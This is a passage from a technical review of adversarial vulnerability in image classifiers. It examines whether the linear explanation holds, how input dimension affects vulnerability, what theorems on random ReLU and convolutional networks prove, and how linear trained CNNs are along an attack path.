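This is good evidence that steep slopes and vulnerability are correlated. It is weaker evidence that curvature is unimportant, because penalties and adversarial training may reduce both slope and curvature. The attacks were also about a sixth as large as the usual 8/255, and any smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

To test the dependence on $n$, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained CNNs with the same number of parameters at every size and spread out the filter weights so that each filter always covered the same fraction of the picture. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability rose with it.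 Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies $n$ by 64 and $\sqrt n$ by 8.

Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size, and strong enough training removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared. Networks at all four image sizes then had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, as if each had shrunk the image to 32 pixels before classifying it.

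The perturbations in this test were only 0.08% of the brightness range, about a fifth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Even over that distance, the loss was not linear. In the networks for 256-pixel images, the gradient at a test image was on average only half as large as in its surroundings. The loss would steepen even if every logit were exactly linear, because its gradient weights the slopes of the logits by the probabilities of the wrong classes, which rise as an attack succeeds.

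The same weighting affects another of their findings. On the training images, the gradients shrank during training and ended up independent of $n$, even without a penalty, while on the test images they grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks revert to the steep slopes they had at initialization. That may be right, but a network that is almost certain of the correct answer has a small loss gradient even if its logits are steep, and networks are usually more certain about images they have trained on. Some of the gap between training and test images would therefore appear even in a purely linear network, whose logits have the same slopes everywhere.

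### What happens to copied pixels?

An enlarged image contains nothing new, so why did it make the CNNs more vulnerable and the linear classifiers hardly at all? Consider a linear classifier and an image in which each pixel $x_i$ appears $c$ times. If the copies have weights $u_{i1},\dots,u_{ic}$, the score and the aligned change are

$$\sum_i x_i\sum_k u_{ik} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\sum_i\sum_k |u_{ik}| .$$

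The score depends only on the total weight of each group of copies, while the attacker's gain depends on the absolute value of every weight.

Suppose one pixel becomes four copies with a total weight of 0.4. If the weights are equal, each is 0.1, and an attack gains $0.4\epsilon$ from the group, as it did from the original pixel. If the weights are instead 0.5, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.3, the total is still 0.4 and the classifier gives every unaltered image the same score. But the attack now gains $1.6\epsilon$, because it can push neighbouring copies in opposite directions.

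Ordinary training does not smooth such weights. All the copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount at each step, and the differences between those weights keep their random initial values. With standard initialisation, these differences are typically proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and there are about $n$ of them. They therefore add an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$ to the change in score that an aligned attack produces, but they have no effect on the score of an unaltered image.

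Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a version of this for non-linear networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, as images made of copied pixels do, training never changes the parts of the first-layer weights that are perpendicular to the subspace, so the network keeps a steep slope in those directions. For images enlarged eightfold on each side, with half of the network's units active, their bound implies that the 2-norm of this slope is almost certainly at least about 0.5 at any image size, while the 2-norm of the image grows with its width.

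Two remedies follow from the proof: starting with smaller weights, and adding a penalty that shrinks all weights throughout training. Melamed and colleagues tested the first on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions of variation within the original 784 dimensions. When the first layer of a three-layer network started with smaller weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks that left the 32 directions had to change an image more to reach the boundary. Attacks confined to the 32 directions were almost unaffected.

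A support vector machine has such a penalty built in. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it is about as smooth across neighbouring pixels as those images are. The noise that Tanay and Griffin added also favours smooth weights, because a classifier with rough weights would respond to it. They also used a strong penalty, and noted that a weaker one would have given fewer errors on unaltered digits.

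CNNs use the same filter at every position, so the argument about copied weights doesn't carry over directly. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' design made it difficult to average the copies of each pixel. They spread out the filter weights by the same factor as they enlarged the images, so a first-layer filter reads only one copy of each original pixel at each position. Max-pooling then keeps the largest value instead of the mean.

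Average pooling should therefore help, and they proved that in a randomly initialised network each average-pooling layer divides the slopes by the square root of the number of values it averages. If average pooling alone reduced the image to one value per channel, vulnerability would no longer depend on $n$. On CIFAR-10, CNNs with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or with convolutions that skip positions, at very similar accuracy. But they were less robust than the theorem predicts, and training had made their slopes about ten times larger than at initialisation.

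In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) dispute that initialisation is the main cause. They point out that if training runs to convergence, the learned weights grow without limit and what remains of the initial weights becomes negligible by comparison. In their model, groups of images differ by small random offsets in directions that carry no useful signal, and the network learns to use these offsets. In their simulations, smaller initial weights or a weight penalty improved robustness only slightly.

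They also surrounded MNIST digits with a border of mid-grey pixels. The border is the same in every image, so it can't help tell the digits apart, but CNNs trained on images with wider borders were easier to attack. A weight on a border pixel shifts a score by the same amount for every unaltered image, so the network can correct for it elsewhere and classify those images just as well. But an attacker can change the pixel. Ordinary training does little to remove such weights, whether they were learned or were there before training began.

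### More pixels need not hurt

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that enlarging images by copying pixels does not make robust classification harder. Any classifier for small digits also works on the enlarged ones if we first average each block of copies. A perturbation that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ changes no average by more than $\epsilon$. For digits enlarged $b$ times on each side, a perturbation must be at least $b$ times as long in the 2-norm to fool this classifier as to fool the original. Tanay and Griffin found a factor within 6% of $b$.

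Shafahi and colleagues then trained CNNs on MNIST digits at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. With ordinary training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool. With adversarial training, the 2-norm at which attacks began to succeed doubled each time the width doubled, so the change needed per pixel stayed the same. Strong adversarial training had a similar effect in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment. Both results suggest that the extra vulnerability of enlarged images comes from the weights that ordinary training finds.

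The number of inputs can't explain why networks are more vulnerable on some kinds of image than on others either. An MNIST digit at 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, but Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 networks much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training.

Even when a model is exactly linear, adding inputs can make it either more robust or more brittle, as Ribeiro and Schön (2022) found for linear regression in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. They derived conditions under which the error under attack grows without limit while the ordinary test error falls to zero. This happens when the norm of the weight vector grows with the number of inputs.

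### Photographs at higher resolution

Unlike an image enlarged by copying pixels, a higher-resolution photograph contains new detail, which could help the network or the attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes. This time they shrank the images from 256 pixels a side instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability again rose with image size. But adversarially trained networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail was useful to them.

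Two other early tests had mostly similar results. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 to separate dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, and the networks for larger images were easier to attack. Their estimates of the number of independent directions in which the photographs vary barely changed, from about 21 to 23 by one method, while the number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes a similar trend for resized images from three standard collections, except that under most of the attacks, robustness also fell when the images became very small.

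Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. For each network, they measured the mean squared pixel change needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

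The square root of that figure is the typical change per pixel, which is easier to compare with the theory. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies $n$ by 39. If slopes followed the $\sqrt n$ law and margins stayed the same, the typical change needed would be 6.25 times smaller. The table shows how many times smaller it actually was for the three CNN designs on two of the tasks, recognising 30 kinds of food and identifying which of ten image generators made a picture.

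| Network | Food, ordinary training | Food, adversarial training | Generators, ordinary training | Generators, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 5.3 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| ResNet50 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| EfficientNet | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Every CNN in the table became easier to attack at the higher resolution, but the rates differed by a factor of almost eight. The same ResNet50 design lost much more robustness on the image-generator task than on the food task. One possible reason is that generators leave traces in fine detail, which shrinking an image removes and a faint perturbation can imitate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest the effect is stronger where classification relies on weak cues.

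Adversarial training had removed the dependence for copied pixels, but it did not do so here. However, the two studies trained their networks differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the network made an error, so a fragile network was trained on only very small perturbations, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used perturbations up to a fixed bound. The 2026 networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, and their filters covered a smaller part of the scene in the larger images.

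Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the images or from the networks. Theorems that attribute vulnerability to high-dimensional data cannot answer this, because the photographs don't meet their assumptions. The distance to an error also doesn't show whether the slopes grew or the margins shrank. The linear explanation only requires the margins to shrink relative to the slopes, and the results with copied pixels show that whether this happens depends on which weights the network learns.

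## Does the accumulation survive the layers of a convolutional network?

In a linear classifier, each pixel affects the score through a single weight. In a CNN, a change to one pixel passes through several layers of filters and activation functions, any of which could cancel or block it. Mathematicians have proved that small changes still add up in many networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained yet, so they have no learned answers that a change could make wrong. In the theorems, the network has one output, whose sign decides between two classes, and an adversarial example is an input close to the original that gives the output the opposite sign.

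### Fully connected networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind. It covers ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most random weights, an attacker following the gradient from an image $x$ flips the output within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The theorem attributes these adversarial examples to the network, so some other classifier could still be robust on the same images. Some earlier theorems instead derived adversarial examples from the distribution of the images, and so applied to every possible classifier.

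Their proof shows that the gradient stays large over this distance, because few of the strongly active ReLUs switch off along the way. It doesn't rule out changes in the gradient's direction, so the attacker may have to keep changing direction too.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that an attack does not need to change direction. For an input of length $\sqrt n$, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes by at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per unit of distance, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is about 2% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A step of constant length is enough to flip the sign of the output, and the function is almost linear over that step.

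With ReLUs, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. But a given unit has only about a $1/\sqrt n$ chance of switching during the step, so the jumps add up to only a small change. The step may cross many linear regions, but their slopes are nearly equal. Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. They also tested networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a single gradient step flipped the output for all 10,000 samples. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but needed more inputs and units.

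Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They concluded that these networks are "locally very similar to random linear functions". The limit on depth matters because they also proved that if the depth grows as a power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.

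Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, needed linearity only along the gradient direction, which is the only direction a one-step attack uses. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and allows activation functions with sharp kinks. They also describe a case in which the attack fails. If the activation function is zero for every input below 1 and the image is very faint, almost no unit switches on, so the network is perfectly linear but flat there, and a small perturbation changes nothing.

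The first proof that random CNNs have adversarial examples used an isoperimetric inequality for rotations instead of linearity. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) considered every copy of an input that can be made by applying the same rotation to the channel values at all positions. (The channels of a photograph are its red, green and blue values.) A random first layer is not biased towards any of these copies. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that $\sigma(-r)=-\sigma(r)$, the output is zero or more for at least half of the copies and zero or less for at least half. The isoperimetric inequality then implies that nearly every copy lies close to one whose output is on the other side of zero.

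The layers after the first can have any width, depth or weights, so the network can be arbitrarily curved. Adversarial examples in random networks therefore do not require local linearity. But Daniely's proof does not show how to find them. Montanari and Wu likewise note that isoperimetric arguments in general explain why adversarial examples are common but not why a gradient step finds them. The distance in Daniely's theorem also depends heavily on the number of input channels, and with only three the theorem guarantees very little.

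### One gradient step in a random CNN

To prove their one-step theorem for random CNNs, Daniely and Mehalel returned to local linearity. Their network has $t$ convolutional layers. At each position $p$ on the grid, a layer holds a vector $h(p)$ with one value per channel, and the next layer computes

$$z(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i\,h(p+o_i).$$

The $o_i$ are the $k$ offsets that the filter covers (nine for a 3-by-3 filter), and each $W_i$ is a matrix of weights that mixes the channels. A smooth activation function follows. The grid wraps around at the edges, there is no pooling, and the output $H(x)$ is a random weighted sum of all the units in the last convolutional layer. All the weights are independent Gaussians with the usual initialization scaling.

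The theorem takes any fixed image with values between −1 and 1. With probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights, one gradient step of bounded 2-norm flips the sign of $H$. The bound depends on the number of layers and the activation function, but not on the size of the image. Because the image's own 2-norm usually grows with the number of pixels, the perturbation becomes fainter by comparison. The proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability:

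1. The output is not too large: $|H(x)|\le a$ for some constant $a$.
2. The gradient is not too short: $\|\nabla H(x)\|\ge C$ for some constant $C$.
3. The gradient hardly changes nearby. At every point within a distance of $2a/C$, it differs from $\nabla H(x)$ by at most $C/3$.

Suppose the output is positive. The attacker moves against the gradient, and chooses the length of the step so that the tangent predicts a fall of $2a$. By the third step, the slope along the way is always at least two thirds of the slope at the start, so the actual fall is at least two thirds of the prediction. Since the output was at most $a$,

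$$H(x')\le a-\tfrac23\cdot 2a=-\tfrac{a}{3},$$

and the sign has flipped. If $a=1$ and the gradient has a length of 0.5, for example, the attacker moves a distance of 4 and the output falls by at least 4/3.

The third step is a quantitative form of local linearity, in which the tangent overestimates the fall in the score by at most half. The first two steps complete the linear explanation by guaranteeing that the slope is large enough compared with the score.

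The second step bears most directly on whether changes survive the layers. At each position, the filters of different channels have independent random weights. For any given direction of change, at least a tenth of the channels respond noticeably, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of channels. A layer can therefore weaken the change only by a limited factor.

The third step depends on the gradient being spread across many units. The change in the gradient is at most a constant multiple of the product of three quantities: the largest gradient of the output with respect to any single unit, the total change in the slopes of the activation functions, and a factor for how much the convolutions can stretch their inputs. As the grid grows, the last two stay bounded, but the first shrinks towards zero because the output depends on more units and only slightly on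 each. So the proof relies on a version of aligned accumulation inside the network, in which many units each contribute a little.

### Why Fourier analysis helps

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs. If a matrix's entries are independent random numbers, there are standard bounds on how large these factors can be. The matrix of a convolution repeats the same weights at every position, so it contains far less randomness than its size suggests. For a 32-by-32 grid with 64 input and 64 output channels, the matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, but a layer with 3-by-3 filters has only 36,864 separate weights.

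Daniely and Mehalel write the input as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution keeps each wave's frequency and changes only its strength and phase in each channel. The large matrix therefore splits into one block per frequency, and each block can be treated on its own. In the example, no block acts on more than 128 dimensions. Standard theory limits the singular values of each block, with a chance of failure of at most 0.01 divided by the number of positions. There are no more blocks than positions, so the limits hold for all blocks with probability at least 0.99. With enough channels, every singular value lies between 0.05 and 30, though the main theorem requires only the upper limit.

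### How much of this applies to a real CNN?

The conditions on width alone exclude most image classifiers. A layer may have at most about twice as many channels as the one before, and every layer, including the input, must have a number of channels proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. The first layer of an ordinary CNN often produces 16, 32 or 64 channels from the three in a colour photograph.

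The constants are also very large. With two convolutional layers and the most favourable activation function, the proof guarantees only that a step of about 47,000 is long enough. A colour photograph with 224 pixels a side and values between −1 and 1 has a 2-norm of at most 388, so the theorem describes what happens as images become extremely large. The true distances are probably far shorter, as they were in Bubeck and colleagues' experiments with fully connected networks. Each additional layer makes the guaranteed distance longer, which is why the depth must stay fixed.

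The proof excludes ReLUs because their slopes jump between 0 and 1. A short step changes the slopes of a smooth activation function only slightly, but it can switch many ReLUs on or off. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs, and a rough count supports this. In a layer with $N$ units, a step of fixed length shifts the input of a typical unit by about $1/\sqrt N$, so about $\sqrt N$ units switch. The vector of slopes therefore changes by about $N^{1/4}$ in the 2-norm. Since the output's gradient with respect to each unit is about $1/\sqrt N$, the effect on the gradient is about $N^{-1/4}$, which shrinks as the layer grows. A proof is harder because it would have to show this for every point near the image.

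The largest gap in the random-weight theorems is that they don't cover training. With weights of length 1, a linear classifier typically gives a CIFAR-10 photograph of length $\sqrt n$ a score of about 1 if the weights are random, but 55 if they line up with the image. Training pushes scores away from zero, which works against the first step of the proof, where scores have to be small. The theorems show that a network can be almost linear and steep enough for small changes to add up. But their small margins come from the random weights, so a trained network's small margins need another explanation.

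In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every digit rescaled to a 2-norm of 28. For most digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This is close to the theoretical scale of 1, though the test does not show how straight gradient descent's path was.

### Do different images share a gradient?

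In an exactly linear network, the gradient is the same at every image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied how much of this uniformity remains in a random network and after training. They computed a one-step perturbation for each image, labelled it with the image's class, and tested whether a linear classifier could separate the perturbations by label.

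For a random two-layer ReLU network with two classes, they proved that, with high probability, a plane separates the perturbations that attack one class from those that attack the other. About half of the hidden units are active for any given image, but the gradient at that image still has a large component along one fixed direction, which is the gradient the network would have if every unit were active. In a wide network, the angle between the two gradients is about 45 degrees. The attack on one class moves along the gradient at the image and the attack on the other moves against it, so the two sets of perturbations fall on opposite sides of the plane. Bubeck and colleagues noted that a step in the same fixed direction would also work in their ReLU theorem. Such a step is a "universal" perturbation, meaning that it does not depend on the image.

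Zhang and colleagues extended their proof to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. They then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.001, a linear classifier separated the perturbations almost perfectly throughout training, while the network's accuracy on the training images rose to 100%. The classifier also worked on perturbations of test images. With a learning rate of 0.1, which changes the weights much more, the perturbations became harder to separate as training went on, but they were still easier to separate linearly than the images themselves.

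Part of this decline comes from the loss. Once the network fits the training images, the errors in its last layer carry less information about the class. Zhang and colleagues partly reversed the decline by computing the perturbations with a softer version of softmax, without changing the network. So the decline doesn't simply measure how far the network has moved from linearity.

Separability is also a different property from local linearity. A network could be exactly linear around every image but have unrelated gradients at different images, which would make the perturbations hard to separate. The gradients could also share a common component but still turn sharply within the distance of an attack. The experiments show that gentle training preserves a shared direction that random networks have, and that more typical training weakens it. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained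 networks remain nearly linear around an image. Answering that requires measuring the network over the distance that an attack moves the image.

### How a perturbation grows

Researchers have also found that perturbations can grow from layer to layer in trained CNNs. Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, saw this while building a denoiser, a second network meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. A denoiser trained only to restore the pixels could remove most of the perturbation and still fail, because the small remainder could distort the classifier's later layers. They therefore trained it to restore the values in the top convolutional layer, or the logits, instead. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the same problem as progressive amplification, and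 reproduces an example in which a perturbation is invisible in the photograph but obvious in the network's feature maps.

Both linear and strongly non-linear layers can produce this growth. If each of ten linear layers stretches a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, it ends up 58 times as long. Random noise grows less because little of it points in the directions that the layers stretch most. Growth alone therefore doesn't show whether the linear explanation or one of its rivals is correct. A better test is whether doubling the perturbation doubles the change in the later layers.

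### Which channels carry it?

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) passed a clean image and its attacked version through the network's first convolutional layer, replaced some of the clean channels with the corresponding attacked ones, and let the rest of the network process the mixture. They used only test images that the network had classified correctly.

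On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 was attacked with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, at the usual bound of 8/255. Replacing one of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing the most damaging three lowered it by 98 points, although most other sets of three had little effect. In a larger CNN trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing four of the 32 channels was enough to lower accuracy by more than 50 points. In a small CNN that separated 3s from 7s, almost half of the 16 channels had to be replaced before accuracy fell seriously.

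The jump from 19 to 98 points could occur without any non-linear interaction between the channels. An image changes class only when its margin reaches zero, so three changes that add up in the logits can cause many errors together even if each causes few on its own.

Concentration in three channels does not rule out aligned accumulation either. On CIFAR-10, each channel of this layer has 1,024 positions, so three channels have 3,072 entries. If a gradient spread evenly over 16 channels were concentrated in three with the same norm, its typical entry would be only 2.3 times larger, so thousands of small contributions could still add up across the image.

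Coppola and Lee repeated the test with two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, and had to replace almost all the channels to do similar damage. This is probably because these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, so they stop just past the decision boundary. Restoring even a few clean channels can then move the image back across it. Auto-PGD may use the whole perturbation limit and push the image well past the boundary. The ranking of channel combinations by their effect on the logits was nearly the same for all three attacks, which suggests that the weak points depend more on the network than on the attack.

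Channels whose filters had a larger 2-norm also tended to be more damaging. This is expected in a linear layer, where doubling a filter's weights doubles its response to the perturbation. But doubling the weights also doubles the response to the clean image, and later layers can undo the difference in scale, so the correlation alone does not establish a cause.

### Small filters favour fine patterns

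The shape of the filters influences what the perturbation looks like. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) argues that small filters, shared across all positions, push both the learned weights and the adversarial perturbations towards high spatial frequencies. A high-frequency pattern changes quickly from one pixel to the next, as a checkerboard does, while a low-frequency pattern changes slowly across the image. A filter a few pixels wide cannot respond to a narrow band of low frequencies alone, because of the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis.

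Caro and colleagues compared three designs to separate the effect of small filters from the effect of sharing them. One used small shared filters, another shared filters as large as the image, and the third small filters with different weights at every position. They added a faint pattern for each class to the CIFAR-10 training and test images, at low, medium or high frequencies, and measured how well linear versions of each design could use it. All the models reached 100% accuracy with the low-frequency pattern. The table gives their test accuracy in the other cases.

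| Linear model | No added pattern | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-sized shared filters, 1 layer | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Image-sized shared filters, 3 layers | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small shared filters, 1 layer | 41.8% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small shared filters, 3 layers | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small unshared filters, 1 layer | 40.7% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Small unshared filters, 3 layers | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

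All six models are linear, so curvature cannot explain the differences. Depth matters even without activation functions because it changes the weights that training produces.

This matters for aligned accumulation because photographs mostly vary slowly from pixel to pixel. Rapidly alternating weights therefore add little to a clean photograph's score, but an attacker can still exploit them, as with copied pixels.

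In non-linear networks, Caro and colleagues used the input gradient in place of the weights and found a similar bias in both the gradients and the PGD perturbations. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the share of the gradient's energy at high frequencies fell as the filters grew from 3 pixels wide to the full width of the image. Among networks trained on ImageNet, attacks on purely convolutional networks had the highest frequencies. Attacks on vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and have no stack of small convolutions, had lower frequencies, especially when the patches were large. However, these measurements describe the pattern of the perturbation, and a lower-frequency attack isn't necessarily a larger one.

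Caro and colleagues' theorem about filter size covers only linear convolutional networks. The bias was clear on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, but the results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Caro and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of useful high-frequency detail in those images.

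## How linear are trained networks over the distance an attack moves?

The theorems about random networks limit how much the gradient can change on the way to an adversarial example. For trained networks, researchers have had to measure it. On a straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the total change in the margin is the average slope along the path:

$$m(x+\delta)-m(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla m(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

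The tangent uses the slope at the start, $\nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$, in place of this average. Only the component of the gradient along $\delta$ enters the dot product, so even large changes in the perpendicular components don't make the tangent less accurate on this path. An attack can also succeed when the tangent is badly wrong. If the tangent predicts that a margin of 5 will fall by 50, a fall of only 10 is still enough for the attack to succeed.

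### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues relied mainly on the success of FGSM. With $\epsilon=0.25$, it made a linear classifier (softmax regression) misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits, and a maxout network 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images at $\epsilon=0.1$, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had rescaled these images, so $\epsilon$ was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.

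If errors lay only in small, scattered pockets, a single step of a fixed size would rarely land in one. But the perturbations were too large to test how accurate the tangent was. On MNIST, the step size of 0.25 was about four times the average change per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues had used to reduce small classifiers to 0% accuracy. FGSM would therefore still work even if the tangent overestimated the damage severalfold. The maxout network also resisted the single step slightly better than the linear classifier did. Its gradient may have changed direction along the step, or its slopes may have been smaller relative to its margins, and we can't tell which from an error rate.

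Goodfellow and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a single image of a handwritten 4. They moved the image along the FGSM direction and recorded all ten logits of a maxout network as $\epsilon$ varied. The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces similar slices through a CIFAR-10 CNN in support of local linearity. The slices show a roughly straight decision boundary near many randomly chosen images, but a boundary can be straight even when the score is not linear.

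### Predicting where each image fails

A stricter test is to use the tangent to predict how far each image must move before the network gets it wrong. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, did this for every MNIST test image. Their attack moved along the gradient of the loss, with its size measured in the 2-norm. Let $s_j$ be the rate at which the logit of class $j$ rises along that direction at the original image. If the logits follow their tangents, class $j$ catches up with the correct class $y$ at

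$$\hat\epsilon_j=\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{s_j-s_y},$$

and the smallest positive value over all wrong classes is the predicted breaking point.

The predictions were close to the true breaking points when those were small, and less accurate for images that needed larger perturbations. This supports local linearity over the distance needed to break the most fragile images. The support is limited, because every smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

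Cubuk and colleagues also measured how the error rate rises with $\epsilon$. If the tangent approximation holds and slopes are similar across images, an attack of size $\epsilon$ should succeed on images whose margin is below a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. The number of such images is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$ if small margins of every size are about equally common. For every network they tested on ImageNet, the error caused by FGSM grew as $\epsilon$ to a power between 0.9 and 1.1. For a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the power was 0.99.

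The ImageNet result holds only for $\epsilon$ below 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 is forty times larger. Even so, a perturbation of 0.2 added 10 to 25 percentage points to the error of every ImageNet network. Many photographs are therefore so close to being misclassified that linearity over this small distance is enough for an attack to succeed.

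Cubuk and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to small margins. In more than 95% of the successful FGSM attacks with $\epsilon$ below 50, the network switched to the class it had originally ranked second. They found nearly the same growth, with a power of 1.2, in a network trained on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels. Their explanation is compatible with the linear one, because the breaking point is the margin divided by the slope. The tangent predicts when an image will fail, but it doesn't explain why so many images start with a small margin.

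### Does the network add the image and the perturbation?

MNIST digits are centred and about the same size, whereas an object in an ImageNet photograph can be anywhere. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested whether three ImageNet CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) behave linearly on such photographs. They removed the softmax and asked whether

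$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+f(\delta),$$

where $f(\delta)$ is the network's response to the perturbation on its own. The two sides disagreed completely. The response to the isolated perturbation had no visible relation to the change that the same perturbation caused in a photograph.

This refutes global linearity, but the linear explanation doesn't depend on it. An isolated perturbation is a faint pattern on a blank background, and it activates different ReLUs than a photograph does. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second test near the photograph. They compared the score at $x+\delta$ with the average of the scores at $x$ and $x+2\delta$, which it would equal if the score changed linearly. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test. At larger perturbations, the score no longer changed at a constant rate, which they attributed to more ReLUs switching off.

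The midpoint test can miss a change of slope close to the image. Suppose a score rises with slope 1 for the first tenth of the distance to $x+\delta$, and with slope 3 after that. At $x+\delta$ it has risen by 2.8. The midpoint of the line gives 2.9, only 4% off, while the tangent at $x$ gives 1, which is 64% off. This pattern is plausible, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that loss gradients at test images were only half as large as in their surroundings. So the midpoint test supports approximate linearity along the path as a whole, but it doesn't show that the gradient at $x$ is accurate.

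Luo and colleagues also tested which part of the perturbation lowers accuracy. They computed the perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part inside a box around the labelled object, or only the part outside. The part inside the box lowered accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation, while the part outside lowered it by about 40 percentage points less. They concluded that CNNs are locally linear in regions containing an object the network recognises, and may be non-linear elsewhere.

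The result shows that the effective weights depend on the image, because a single fixed set of weights would be unlikely to follow the object from one image to the next. It doesn't show that the network responds non-linearly to the background, since the response could be exactly linear with a small slope. Also, AlexNet's perturbations in this test came from Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser, which had already concentrated them on the object, so keeping only the background removed most of the perturbation.

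Cropping gave a further hint of additivity. When Luo and colleagues applied the CNN only to a region around the object, accuracy recovered almost to its level without an attack. They argue that the score near a photograph is the sum of a term from the object and a term from the perturbation, and that training makes only the first term robust to changes of position and scale. Any account in which the perturbation depends on exact pixel positions would predict much the same result.

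Random perturbations are less informative. In *Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Aghdam, Heravi and Puig made 100 random perturbations of each length around correctly classified images. They found almost no correlation between the distances among the perturbed images and the distances among the network's outputs. This is weak evidence of strong non-linearity because, as they point out, a single weight matrix can rearrange distances too. In so many dimensions, random perturbations of the same length are also nearly the same distance apart, so there is little variation in distance for any function to preserve.

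### Counting the regions on the way

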